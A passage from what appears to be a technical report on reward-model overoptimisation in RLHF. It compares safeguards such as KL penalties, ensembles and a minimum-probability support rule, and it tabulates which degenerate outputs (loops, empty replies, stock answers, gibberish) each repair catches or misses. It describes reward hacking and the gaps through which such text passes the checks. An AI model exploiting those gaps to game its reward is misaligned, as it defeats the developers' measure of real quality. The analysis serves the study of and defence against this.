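The method nevertheless scored highest according to the larger reward model with all three sizes of small reward model, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A KL penalty allowed overoptimisation at smaller distances from the original model. Ensembles of four reward models also did worse, whether they used the lowest of the four scores or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. The team suggests that all four models can give the same unfamiliar replies scores that are too high, and when those scores are similar the disagreement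 penalty has no effect.

In a further test, GPT-4o compared replies with those of the original model.

| Training method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest reward in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Support rule | 57.5% | 61.5% |

None of these tests looked specifically at loops or stock answers, and the rule can miss both because it sets a minimum probability for each token but no maximum. Once a loop starts, the language-modelling layer will probably give each repeated token a high probability, even if the comparisons contained no loops, because language models generally tend to copy earlier text. A stock answer made of common words passes just as easily. However, the trained model's replies stayed at a moderate length, while training without a safeguard pushed replies close to the maximum length, so endless padding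 was apparently not a problem in these runs.

The rule works well against gibberish. At any position, at most 10,000 tokens can each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, at least four in five random tokens fail. The mixture of loop and random tokens that satisfied the band would almost certainly fail too. But a text passes if every token has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With 100 tokens, such a text has a total log-likelihood of about −690 nats and would probably make little sense.

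LLaMA-7B's average probability for empty replies was just high enough to pass the threshold, and Alpaca's was well below it. A model trained on comparisons without empty replies would presumably reject empty replies on most prompts.

The rule can also reject good text. If one token in 1,000 in good writing falls below the threshold, about 39% of 500-token replies contain at least one such token. The rule may therefore limit how much a model can improve on the answers in the comparisons.

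### What each repair catches

The table shows what to expect if a developer uses each measure alone. Most entries are predictions based on how the measure works, because few researchers have tested these measures on every kind of degenerate text.

| Repair | Loops | Empty replies | Stock answers | Boilerplate | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band on mean log-likelihood | Yes, unless mixed with improbable text | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, unless mixed with improbable text | Yes, unless mixed with probable text |
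| Likelihood ratio | Yes, if both models copy equally well | Usually | Not if fine-tuning made them common | Usually | No |
| Correction for compressibility | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lempel-Ziv penalty | Yes, if the repeats are exact and close together | No | No | No | No |
| Similarity to other samples | Sometimes | Yes, if other replies have content | No, and it may favour them | Usually | Yes |
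| Distance in the reward model's representation | If the reward model represents them differently | Probably | Not if the comparisons include them | Probably | Usually |
| Support in the reward model's data | No | Usually | No | Sometimes | Mostly |
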